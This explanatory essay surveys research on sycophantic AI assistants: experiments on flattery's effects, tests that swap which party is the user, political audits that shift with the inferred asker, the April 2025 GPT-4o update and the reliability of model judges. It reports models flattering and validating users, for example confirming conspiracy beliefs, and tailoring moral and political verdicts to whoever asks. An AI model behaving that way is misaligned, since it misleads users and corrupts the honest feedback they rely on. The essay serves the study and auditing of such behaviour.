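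Another explanation for the first of these results is that weekly users may have given the chatbot more weight, since they also found the conversations in the experiment more useful. In the example, a tenant who expects no flattery but raises *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 ends up at 8.8 instead of 9.2. She moves further towards the middle only because she trusts the assistant more. The two explanations can be told apart when the more sycophantic chatbot's advice is more extreme than the user's own view, because discounting the advice should then protect users, while merely trusting it more should push them further out.

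The choice of comparison explains much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose someone rates his own conduct in a quarrel at +10, a fair judge would rate it at −10, and he gives the assistant's rating a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for his own. An honest assistant would bring him down to +6, while a flattering one that says +10 would leave him at +10. The flattery has an effect of 4 points compared with the honest answer, but no effect compared with his original view.

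Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared flattery with criticism but, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, lacked a group that received no advice. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. A neutral assistant would have helped separate the two effects, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing an affirming AI with one that sets out several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies also include an AI that challenges users.

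Flattery can do harm even if it only leaves people's views unchanged, because someone who asks for advice loses the correction an honest adviser would have given. The students in Bo and colleagues' study already had mistaken ideas, and the agreeable chatbot failed to correct them.

The kind of question probably matters too. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were leaning one way on a problem they had read about a minute earlier, and few probably felt their character was at stake. Someone who has fallen out with her sister has had longer to settle on her version of events. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects on questions tied to identity, such as politics and conflicts between groups. Their moral tasks show that flattery doesn't always make people firmer in their moral choices, but deciding how much of $3 to give away is a weak test of how flattery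 affects a family quarrel.

The evidence on taste is thinner still. Only one of the 30 tasks showed a hint of a widening gap, and it asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be due to chance. There is also no correct price to converge on, so a wider gap might only mean the conversation had helped people work out what they liked.

The expert survey and the approval ratings suggest that both researchers and users can misjudge flattery. Researchers overestimated how far it would drive people apart, and many users did not notice it. It is therefore hard to tell from a measured effect on opinion whether users noticed the flattery, or from users' opinions of their assistant how it affected them.

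A learned discount also can't correct for how much flattery varies between answers. Suppose the assistant adds 6 points of flattery on average, but adds none to half its answers and 12 to the other half. If the tenant always subtracts 6, she ends up at 6.8 after an honest answer and at 9.2 after a heavily flattering one. Over many questions, her average is 8, the same as if the assistant had never flattered her. But on any single question she is off by 1.2 points, and she can't tell in which direction.

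## Comparing the answers different users get

A user who can't tell how much flattery an answer contains can compare it with the answer someone else gets. The Greek writer Plutarch recommended this kind of comparison about 1,900 years ago in *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend* (*Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, translated by Frank Cole Babbitt in 1927).

Plutarch's flatterer is hard to recognise because he takes on the tastes of whoever he is with. He hunts with a huntsman. With a studious young man he grows a beard and talks about Plato, and with a rich drinker he shaves it off and calls for wine. Each thinks he has met someone like himself. Plutarch advises watching whether the man likes and praises the same things when he is with different people, as a true friend would.

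Plutarch says an easier way to catch a flatterer is to pretend to change your mind. If you criticise a friend you used to praise, the flatterer will say that he took a dislike to that friend long ago. If you then praise the friend again, the flatterer will share your pleasure. He has no view of his own, and "like a mirror, he only catches the images of alien feelings".

Chatbot users can seldom see how their assistant answers other people, but any of them can pretend to have changed their minds and see whether its answer changes too. This test is more informative if they give no reasons, because an honest adviser may also change position after hearing a good argument.

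### Why changing only the user works

Researchers run a version of Plutarch's first test by keeping the question the same and changing only the user. If the substance of the answer changes, either the user or chance caused the difference.

Two users can get different answers by chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Klem and Peters gave every pair of accounts to the chat apps three times, in fresh conversations. In 91.4% of cases, all three runs gave the same result on whether the assistant had cleared both parties. Suppose an assistant departs from its usual verdict in 10% of its answers, no matter who asks. Two users who each asked once would then get different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each user asked three times and took the majority verdict, the figure would fall to about 5%.

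Subtraction can also expose a bias in ratings. Suppose the tenant who supports rent control and the landlord who opposes it both rate the answer she received. In the earlier formula, rating = quality + *b* × match, let quality be 5 and *b* be 2 for both of them. The answer fits her views but not his:

her rating − his rating = (5 + 2 × 1) − (5 + 2 × 0) = 2

The quality cancels out, leaving only the match term, so the difference would still be 2 if the quality were 3 or 8. The tenant couldn't have learned this from her own ratings alone.

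Both people must rate the same answer. If the landlord instead rated the flattering answer he received, also of quality 5, he would give it a 7 too, and their ratings would not differ. The calculation is also valid only if they would agree about quality when neither had a stake in the question. If he knows more about housing than she does, part of the difference may come from his knowledge.

### Hearing a quarrel from each side

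*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test that Klem and Peters ran on chat apps. It tested eleven models on 1,591 pairs of accounts. Each pair consisted of a Reddit post and GPT-4o's retelling of it from the other side, and the models could only clear or blame the narrator.

This design addresses an objection to simpler tests. If a model sides with someone whom Reddit readers blamed, it may just be applying different moral standards from theirs. But under any consistent standard, who is innocent in a conflict should not depend on who is telling the story.

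On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both parties' framing of the conflict in 76% of pairs and validated both parties in 60%. The validation figure is weaker evidence of flattery, since two people in a quarrel can both have understandable feelings.

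Some of the 48% may be inconsistency rather than flattery. A model that guessed at random would clear both parties in a quarter of the pairs and blame both in another quarter. So a model that often clears both but almost never blames both is favouring the narrator.

Rewriting the posts is another source of error. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project from 2026, Alexis Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the narrator did wrong, it is reasonable for the model to judge that the narrator was not at fault. When Wang used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of moral sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

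Most such tests also use the access that companies provide for software developers, whereas the public uses apps. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on developer access. In their own comparison, ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through developer access. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through developer access but in only 43.0% in its app. Companies add their own instructions to their apps, which might explain the differences, but Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause from their experiment. A model's low score in a laboratory test is therefore limited evidence of how its app will behave.

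### Changing only which side is "mine"

In the both-sides test, the model is given only one account at a time, so the information differs between the two users' versions. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) removed this difference by always including both accounts. They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances, with one paragraph from each party. They varied only which paragraph was labelled "my side" and which came first. The model then had to answer in one word whether it sided with the user or the other person.

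The merits cancel here much as quality did in the ratings. If the model favours the user by a fixed amount, called the pull, then:

support for Party A when A is the user = merits + pull

support for Party A when B is the user = merits − pull

Subtracting the second from the first gives twice the pull. Christian and Mazor measured support in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model would side with Party A. The average difference was 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise consider a toss-up, a difference of 9.34 means that moving the word "my" would raise the probability of its siding with Party A from about 1% to about 99%.

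Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 usually did too, but sometimes favoured the other party. Both models are now old, and in ordinary conversation they could have hedged instead of choosing a side. But they had both accounts in full, so a missing fact can't explain the change.

Telling the models to be fair worked badly. Qwen stayed strongly biased towards the user whatever the instruction. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know this. Telling it not to be sycophantic made its answers biased against the user, with an average difference of −5.94. A user might mistake such a harsh answer for an honest one.

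Christian and Mazor had more success when they hid the user's identity. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. This copy couldn't favour the user because its prompt didn't show which side was the user's. They then gave the copy's verdict to the original model, which still had that information and made the final decision.

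This reduced the bias much more than any of the instructions did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed a blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. So the label still influenced the final answer after the model had seen a verdict reached without it. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but gaps of five to seven points are weak evidence for that stronger claim.

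### Separating the user's pull from the assistant's lean

The same pair of answers can show an assistant's own position. Suppose judges score answers about rent control from −4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly in favour), and they give the answer to the tenant +3 and the answer to the landlord −1. Half the difference, 2, is how far each user's view shifts the answer. The average, +1, is how far the assistant leans towards rent control regardless of who is asking.

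Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, applied this arithmetic to six recent models and 220 questions without a correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, a user leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's views, which is tailored flattery. Grok 4.6 moved towards its own opinion, which is closer to a group slant. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B did neither and gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

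These last two models look almost identical in the comparison, but when they had to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Similar answers therefore show that the user's opinion made little difference, but they don't show whether the assistant has an unstated opinion.

All six models could argue for either side almost equally well when asked. A user who wants to see what her usual answer leaves out can therefore ask for the best case against her view. This gives her some of the material that a person on the other side might have received, but it doesn't test for flattery, because the assistant is doing what she asked.

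### What one person can do alone

Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister over their father's care. She can adapt Christian and Mazor's method by writing down both accounts, calling the sisters Person D and Person Q, and asking who is more at fault. In a new conversation, she says that she is Person D, and in another that she is Person Q. If the verdict changes to favor whichever sister she says she is, the assistant is siding with the user. Because answers also vary by chance, she should repeat each version a few times and sometimes swap the order of the accounts.

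Her sister's account is difficult to write. She may not know what her sister would say, and she may leave out the same kinds of details that GPT-4o did in its retellings. She could ask her sister to write it, if they are still speaking. Otherwise the test can still show that the assistant favours the user, but the blind verdict will depend on a one-sided description of the quarrel.

Retelling the story in the third person is simpler, but it changes an assistant's tone more than its judgment. When Reddit readers had blamed a post's author, GPT-4o validated that author 76 percentage points more often than human commenters did. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, the gap fell to 32 points. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both parties fell only from 40% to 35%, and the share for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 67% to 68%.

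A third-person story can also reveal which person in it is the user. In some of these tests, Qwen and DeepSeek still addressed the user as "you". If the woman describes one sister's exhaustion in detail and only briefly mentions the other's, the assistant can probably guess which one is asking. *ELEPHANT*'s results for third-person stories are more useful than those of *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of ambiguous social situations. There, models aligned with a first-person narrator in four of nine answers about teachers and students, and with a third-person narrator in none of nine. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance.

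The tenant's question about rent control is already neutral, but the assistant's memory contains the cue, so she can ask the question once as usual and once with memory switched off. Starting a new conversation may not be enough, since stored notes can carry over. She can also check for standing instructions about how the assistant should treat her. If the answer without memory gives more weight to studies that support the landlord's side, the assistant was probably using stored information about her.

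Plutarch's trick is even easier. She can tell the assistant in one conversation that she has come to doubt rent control, and in another that she is more convinced of it than ever, and see whether it agrees both times. But this only tests how the assistant responds to a stated opinion, not to what it remembers about her.

### Checks that Reddit users describe

Some users have worked out checks like these themselves. Noshin and colleagues used 73 search terms to find 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people on the ChatGPT forum. Users posed as somebody else, submitted weak ideas, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, and looked for contradictions between its answers.

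Others tried to hide what they hoped to hear. One user compared two ways of asking ChatGPT about bananas. If you say you felt unwell after eating one and ask whether bananas are an allergen, it tends to warn you. If you ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, its answer is more balanced. But the second question also leaves out the symptom, so the answers should differ. A fair test would mention the symptom in both questions and change only what the user says she believes about its cause.

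Users also mentioned comparing ChatGPT with another company's chatbot, which changes the assistant but keeps the user the same. If one chatbot praises a user's business plan and the other criticises it, the critical one may be wrong. If both praise the plan, both may be flattering her.

About 8% of the discussions were about custom instructions, often ones telling ChatGPT to challenge the user. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that such instructions can overcorrect. Plutarch also warned that skilled flatterers pretend to be frank. A user whose assistant criticises her plan because she asked for criticism still doesn't know how good the plan is.

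Noshin and colleagues' sample is good evidence that ordinary people can think of these checks, but not that the checks work. Nobody re-ran the users' tests or verified that the answers they complained about were flattering. Someone who posed as another person and got the same answer had little reason to post about it, so the forum probably makes the checks look more revealing than they are. Its members also tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most chatbot users. The 8% is a share of the discussions selected by the search terms, so it doesn't measure how many users give such instructions.

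### Which differences count

Some differences between the answers users get are legitimate, so a comparison needs a rule for deciding which ones matter. For factual questions, the facts and the stated strength of the evidence should stay the same, but the examples and tone can change.

Personal advice is harder to compare, because two people can need different advice about the same quarrel. An assistant might tell one sister to apologise for shouting and the other to apologise for missing hospital visits. These answers differ but are consistent. The assistant would contradict itself if it told each sister that the whole quarrel was the other's fault.

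When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong and both may be, but the comparison doesn't show which. The woman will probably be tempted to keep the answer she liked. The experiment in which users saw an AI validate both sides suggests that seeing the contradiction may also lower her opinion of the assistant more than it changes her mind about her sister.

Hiding the user's identity keeps an assistant from tailoring its verdict to that user, but the verdict can still favor one group's values. An assistant that always puts family harmony first would tell two sisters to make up, whether it saw them only as Person D and Person Q or was answering one of them by name.

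Questions of taste, such as whether sonnets are better than free verse, may have no correct answer. But a user who finds that the assistant gives someone else the opposite ranking can reasonably stop treating its rankings as judgments of quality.

### Flattery that a comparison misses

If an assistant flatters every user, comparing their answers will not reveal it. Two first-time novelists who compare answers will find that the assistant called both manuscripts ready for a publisher. In the rating formula, match is 1 for both of them, so the difference between their ratings is 0, however large *b* is.

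Detecting this kind of flattery requires another standard of comparison. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used human advice as a baseline for open-ended requests and found that the models validated users in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for the human advisers. This suggests that the models give nearly everyone generous replies, although the human advisers were strangers online and may have been colder than good advisers should be.

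A novelist could instead ask about her manuscript while posing as an editor deciding whether to buy it. A much lower opinion would suggest that the earlier praise depended on her being the author. But the assistant might also be finding faults because it expects an editor to want them. She could get clearer evidence by submitting a chapter she has deliberately made worse. If the praise stays the same, it has little to do with the writing.

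Another weakness of testing with a pretended identity is that the tenant can switch off her assistant's memory but can't replace it with a landlord's. If she writes "I am a landlord", she gives the assistant one explicit cue, whereas a real landlord's assistant may have a year of his conversations to draw on. Jain and colleagues found that models responded very differently to a chat history and to a summary of it, so a one-sentence label could easily produce more or less tailoring than a real history.

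Assistants may also respond differently to invented problems than to real ones. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, users' stated views affected the answers less when users faced the decision themselves than when they raised it as a hypothetical question. The average difference was about half a point on a scale with a maximum of 4. A user who tries out a hypothetical case may therefore see more flattery than she would get when asking for real advice.

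Real users could avoid this problem by comparing their own answers, but chats are private, and two people seldom ask the same question in the same words. The mother and her 15-year-old are unusual because they asked about the same evening and live in the same house, so they could show each other their phones.

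## What audits of many users reveal and what they average away

Developers hold the conversations of all their users, so they could compare the answers different users get. An aggregate audit measures many users, conversations or test questions and summarizes the results in statistics. It can detect patterns too faint or rare for any one user to notice, but some of the most familiar statistics hide tailored flattery.

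### How tailoring cancels out

Suppose half of an assistant's users are tenants who support rent control and half are landlords who oppose it. On a scale where positive numbers favor rent control, the assistant's answers score +1 for tenants and −1 for landlords. The mean slant is 0, so by that measure the assistant looks as neutral as one that gives everyone a balanced answer. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their mean, is 1 for the tailoring assistant and 0 for the balanced one.

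Mean approval is a worse guide because tailoring raises it. The table compares five assistants using the earlier formula, rating = quality + *b* × match, with quality set to 5 and *b* set to 2. The slope is the change in slant for each one-point change in the user's view, where tenants count as +1 and landlords as −1.

| Assistant | Slant for tenants | Slant for landlords | Mean slant | Spread | Slope | Mean rating |
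|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fixed lean | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tailoring | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 7 |
| Contrary | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Erratic | ±1 at random | ±1 at random | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A developer who looked only at ratings would release the tailoring assistant. The spread between users reveals a problem with it, but the spread is the same for the contrary and erratic assistants. The slope distinguishes all three. The correlation between slant and the user's view does too, but it measures how consistently the answers follow the user, not how far. An assistant that always shifted by 0.01 in the user's direction would have a correlation of 1, even though the shift would be too small to matter.

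The slope is 0 for the assistant with a fixed lean and would also be 0 for one that praised every manuscript. Detecting either fault requires an outside standard, such as the research on rent control or the human advice that Cheng and colleagues compared their models against.

The table's comparison also works only if tenants and landlords ask the same question. In real conversations a tenant may ask about evictions and a landlord about taxes, so they would get different answers even if the assistant ignored who they were. Auditors can avoid this by writing the questions themselves, though this makes the conversations somewhat less realistic.

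### Measuring the slope

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) estimated such a slope for 18 models using 349 factual claims, for example that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by a certain amount. Two language models wrote 32 sceptical, neutral or credulous messages about each claim, and the researchers removed any that contained new evidence. To measure how strongly each message and each answer supported the claim, the same two models estimated what someone who expressed that attitude would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true.

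For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

log-odds of the answer = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the message

The constant *α* accounts for the model's baseline estimate of how plausible the claim is, and *β* measures how far its answer moves with how sure the user sounds. The Pander Score is the average *β* multiplied by 100. If one user is undecided and another sounds 90% sure, their log-odds differ by about 2.2. If a model with a score of 28 answers 50% to the first user, it would answer 65% to the second. With a score of 70, it would answer 82% to the second.

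The table shows scores for six flagship models of August 2026.

| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

In the conversational messages, users mostly wanted a question answered. In the others, they set a task that took the claim for granted. For example, a doctor might say that a patient's symptoms pose no serious risk and ask for a report supporting discharge. The researchers kept only tasks for which the truth of the claim mattered, and all 18 models deferred more on these than in conversation. An audit limited to conversation would have found almost no sycophancy in Claude Fable 5.

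The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the messages than when Gemini 3 Flash did. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that it would ignore users' opinions if they were phrased differently.

The score averages slopes across claims, so opposite slopes can also cancel out. A model that followed users on half the claims and contradicted them equally strongly on the other half would score 0. Readers could see this in the individual slopes but not on a leaderboard.

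A score of 0 could also mean that a model never changes its position, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge. Since their messages contain no new evidence, the test can't distinguish independence from stubbornness. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments on updating, instructions that made models defer less to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 across the leading models they tested. An audit of sycophancy therefore needs a second test, in which the user is right or has good evidence and the model should change its position.

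### The auditor as a user

Many political audits give a model a standard questionnaire without saying who is asking, then place its answers on a scale from left to right. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) examined whether models adapt to the auditor too.

The researchers gave six models three questionnaires: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz on political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Pew had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered the survey questions, so the researchers could calculate which party each model's answer was closer to.

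All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The researchers then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence about the asker. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses. The table shows the range across the six models on the 500 survey questions.

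| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points across models and moved all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six crossed from left to right. The progressive cue raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. When the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the share stayed within 5 points of its original level.

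GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. Only 14% to 15% of their answers to the conservative were still closer to Democrats. If an auditor pooled either model's answers to the two partisans, about half would be closer to each party, and the model would look almost perfectly balanced.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the progressive cue had little effect because the models already assumed that the auditor wanted left-leaning answers. They asked the models to describe the unnamed person asking the 30 most partisan questions, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. The models usually cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. In another test, the models had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear. When nobody was named, 75% of their picks were the answer that Democrats favoured, compared with 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative.

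A simpler explanation for the uneven shifts is that the models had less room to move left. If 75% of a model's answers are already closer to Democrats, that share can rise by only 25 points but fall by 75. The progressive cue moved the models through roughly half of the available range, and the conservative cue through about 40% to 80%, so most of the imbalance disappears on this measure. Models that started further left also moved further right in response to the conservative cue, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign of accommodation rather than fixed ideology. But a ceiling would produce the same correlation, as they note, and there were only six models.

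The ceiling weakens the small shift for progressives as evidence that the models were already tailoring their answers to a left-leaning auditor, though it doesn't explain away the large shift for conservatives. Two other results also count against that idea. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the unnamed asker at 3.9 on average, almost at the midpoint. And when the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the models' answers to the 30 most partisan questions moved away from the Democrats' by only about 0.03 on the researchers' distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the answers leaned left mainly because they were tailored to an academic, they should have leaned noticeably less for a retiree. The models may have said that the asker wanted the Democratic answer simply because they rated it best.

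Törnberg and Schimmel say that the original lean is real, and that they haven't shown it would vanish under a neutral prompt. They also accept that the models probably treated the conservative cue partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Their advice still holds that auditors should vary who is asking, and report both the original lean and how far it moves. A conservative who reads that a model leans left may expect it to argue with her, but it is more likely to agree.

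### What developers' political audits vary

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an audit that comes closer to this because it varies the political slant of the questions. It has five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One kind, user escalation, is a form of tailored flattery in which the answer mirrors and amplifies the user's political stance.

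OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Charged liberal questions distorted answers most, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative cues had the larger effect, but the two studies measured different things. If a model starts at −1, slightly left of neutral, and each side's wording can pull it by 1, a liberal question moves it to −2 and a conservative one moves it to 0. A grader who measures distance from neutral would give the second answer a perfect score, although the model moved just as far to please the user.

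OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and homework. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate helps in judging how often bias occurs overall, but not how often it occurs when someone asks about politics.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of opposed prompts that Anthropic wrote on 150 topics, such as requests for arguments in favour of Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%.

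This test checks whether people who ask for a persuasive essay get an equally good one whatever their politics, as they should. But a model that flattered both sides equally well could score 100%. Anthropic's separate count of answers that acknowledge opposing views is more relevant to flattery. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%, though a low rate is hard to interpret when many prompts asked for one side of the argument.

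In an update on election safeguards before the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic again said it aims to treat different viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. Both companies' 2025 tests vary what the user writes, but neither keeps the question fixed while changing the user's stated identity or stored profile, so they would miss an assistant that answers the tenant's neutral question about rent control differently because her stored profile lists her as a renter.

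### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release of a flattering model in April 2025 shows what can happen when a developer relies on average approval. The company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. Users complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

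In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a new reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

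Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users. After spending time talking to the model, some expert testers said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for a launch measured. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the expert testers' concerns.

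The A/B tests support the argument that people can't see this kind of flattery, since users who received it approved of it on average and their ratings didn't reveal a problem. But the public's reaction counts against it, because users identified within days a fault that the company's measurements had missed.

An A/B test can favour a new model even when many users object to it. If 60% of users preferred the new model and 40% the old one, the test would favour the new one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so that 40% would be 200 million people, far more than enough for a public outcry. OpenAI's posts don't give the actual shares, and complaints alone can't show whether most users noticed the flattery.

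The circumstances also made this flattery unusually easy to detect. It appeared suddenly, so regular users could compare the new answers with the previous week's. It was conspicuous too, although OpenAI said the model went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A model that adapted more slowly and quietly to each user's politics would give people neither clue. The episode is therefore strong evidence that people can see flattery, but only weak evidence about whether they can see it when it matches their own convictions.

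OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and letting behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first post, OpenAI also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. This could give users more control, but it could also reduce complaints without reducing flattery if people choose the personality that flatters them the way they like.

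### How people rated worrying conversations

Large audits of real conversations can find harms that most users never encounter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own values or lead to actions that don't fit those values.

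A severe risk of distorted beliefs occurred in about one conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk of distorted values in about one in 2,100. In Anthropic's summary, the rate for a severe risk of distorted actions is one in 6,000. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk also varies by topic, which the overall average doesn't show. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

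Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. In some of the worst cases, users described everyday events as proof of a conspiracy against them and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most often the users asked for validation, then built on Claude's answer when they asked for more.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

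The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave fewer thumbs-up than average, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more. This is some of the most direct evidence from everyday use that people can approve of an answer that misleads them.

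This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the signs used to detect harm also reflect how satisfied users are. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give poor ratings. It identified distorted beliefs partly by remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which pleased users make. A user who adopted a false belief, discovered the mistake a month later and never returned would not appear in the data as dissatisfied.

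The people who rate conversations are a small and unusual group, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more critical answer. The share of worrying conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. The people who leave ratings, or the conversations they choose to rate, may have changed.

They also tested whether a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, would discourage such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each of 360 invented conversations designed to elicit them, and the preference model chose among the 32. Its choices did not much change how common the worrying answers were. Choosing by user approval alone would probably have made them more common, since users rated worrying conversations above average. Because the preference model's choices made so little difference, more training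 with it would probably not remove the problem.

### Who audits the auditor

Nearly all of these audits use language models as judges, because people couldn't read a million conversations and privacy rules would often forbid them to. The judges have usually also been trained on human preferences. If those preferences favour flattery, the training that leads an assistant to flatter may also lead a judge not to mark flattery as a fault.

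Anthropic compared its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed in 94% of cases, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models were more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Two people who are each right 92% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on about 85% of yes-or-no questions (0.92² + 0.08²). Two models that get the same 10% of those questions wrong will agree on all of them, though each is less accurate than either person.

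Judges from different companies seem to differ in some ways. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, on a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed although one was merely polite and didn't do what the user had asked. A second judge from another company can expose such differences, but not a bias that both judges learned from similar human ratings.

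Checking AI judges against human ratings has limits too. Claude Opus 4.5, the main judge in the study of disempowerment, came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of cases. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a judge that answered "mild" every time would be within one level except in severe cases. And if the human raters have the bias in question, a judge that agrees with them has it too.

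Auditors can reduce the problem by asking a question that judges can answer without approving of the text. Botas and colleagues had judges estimate how strongly a text supports a claim. These estimates correlated with the human consensus at 0.77 for answers and 0.83 for users' messages. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5, from a third company, as a judge, none of the clear differences between models reversed direction.

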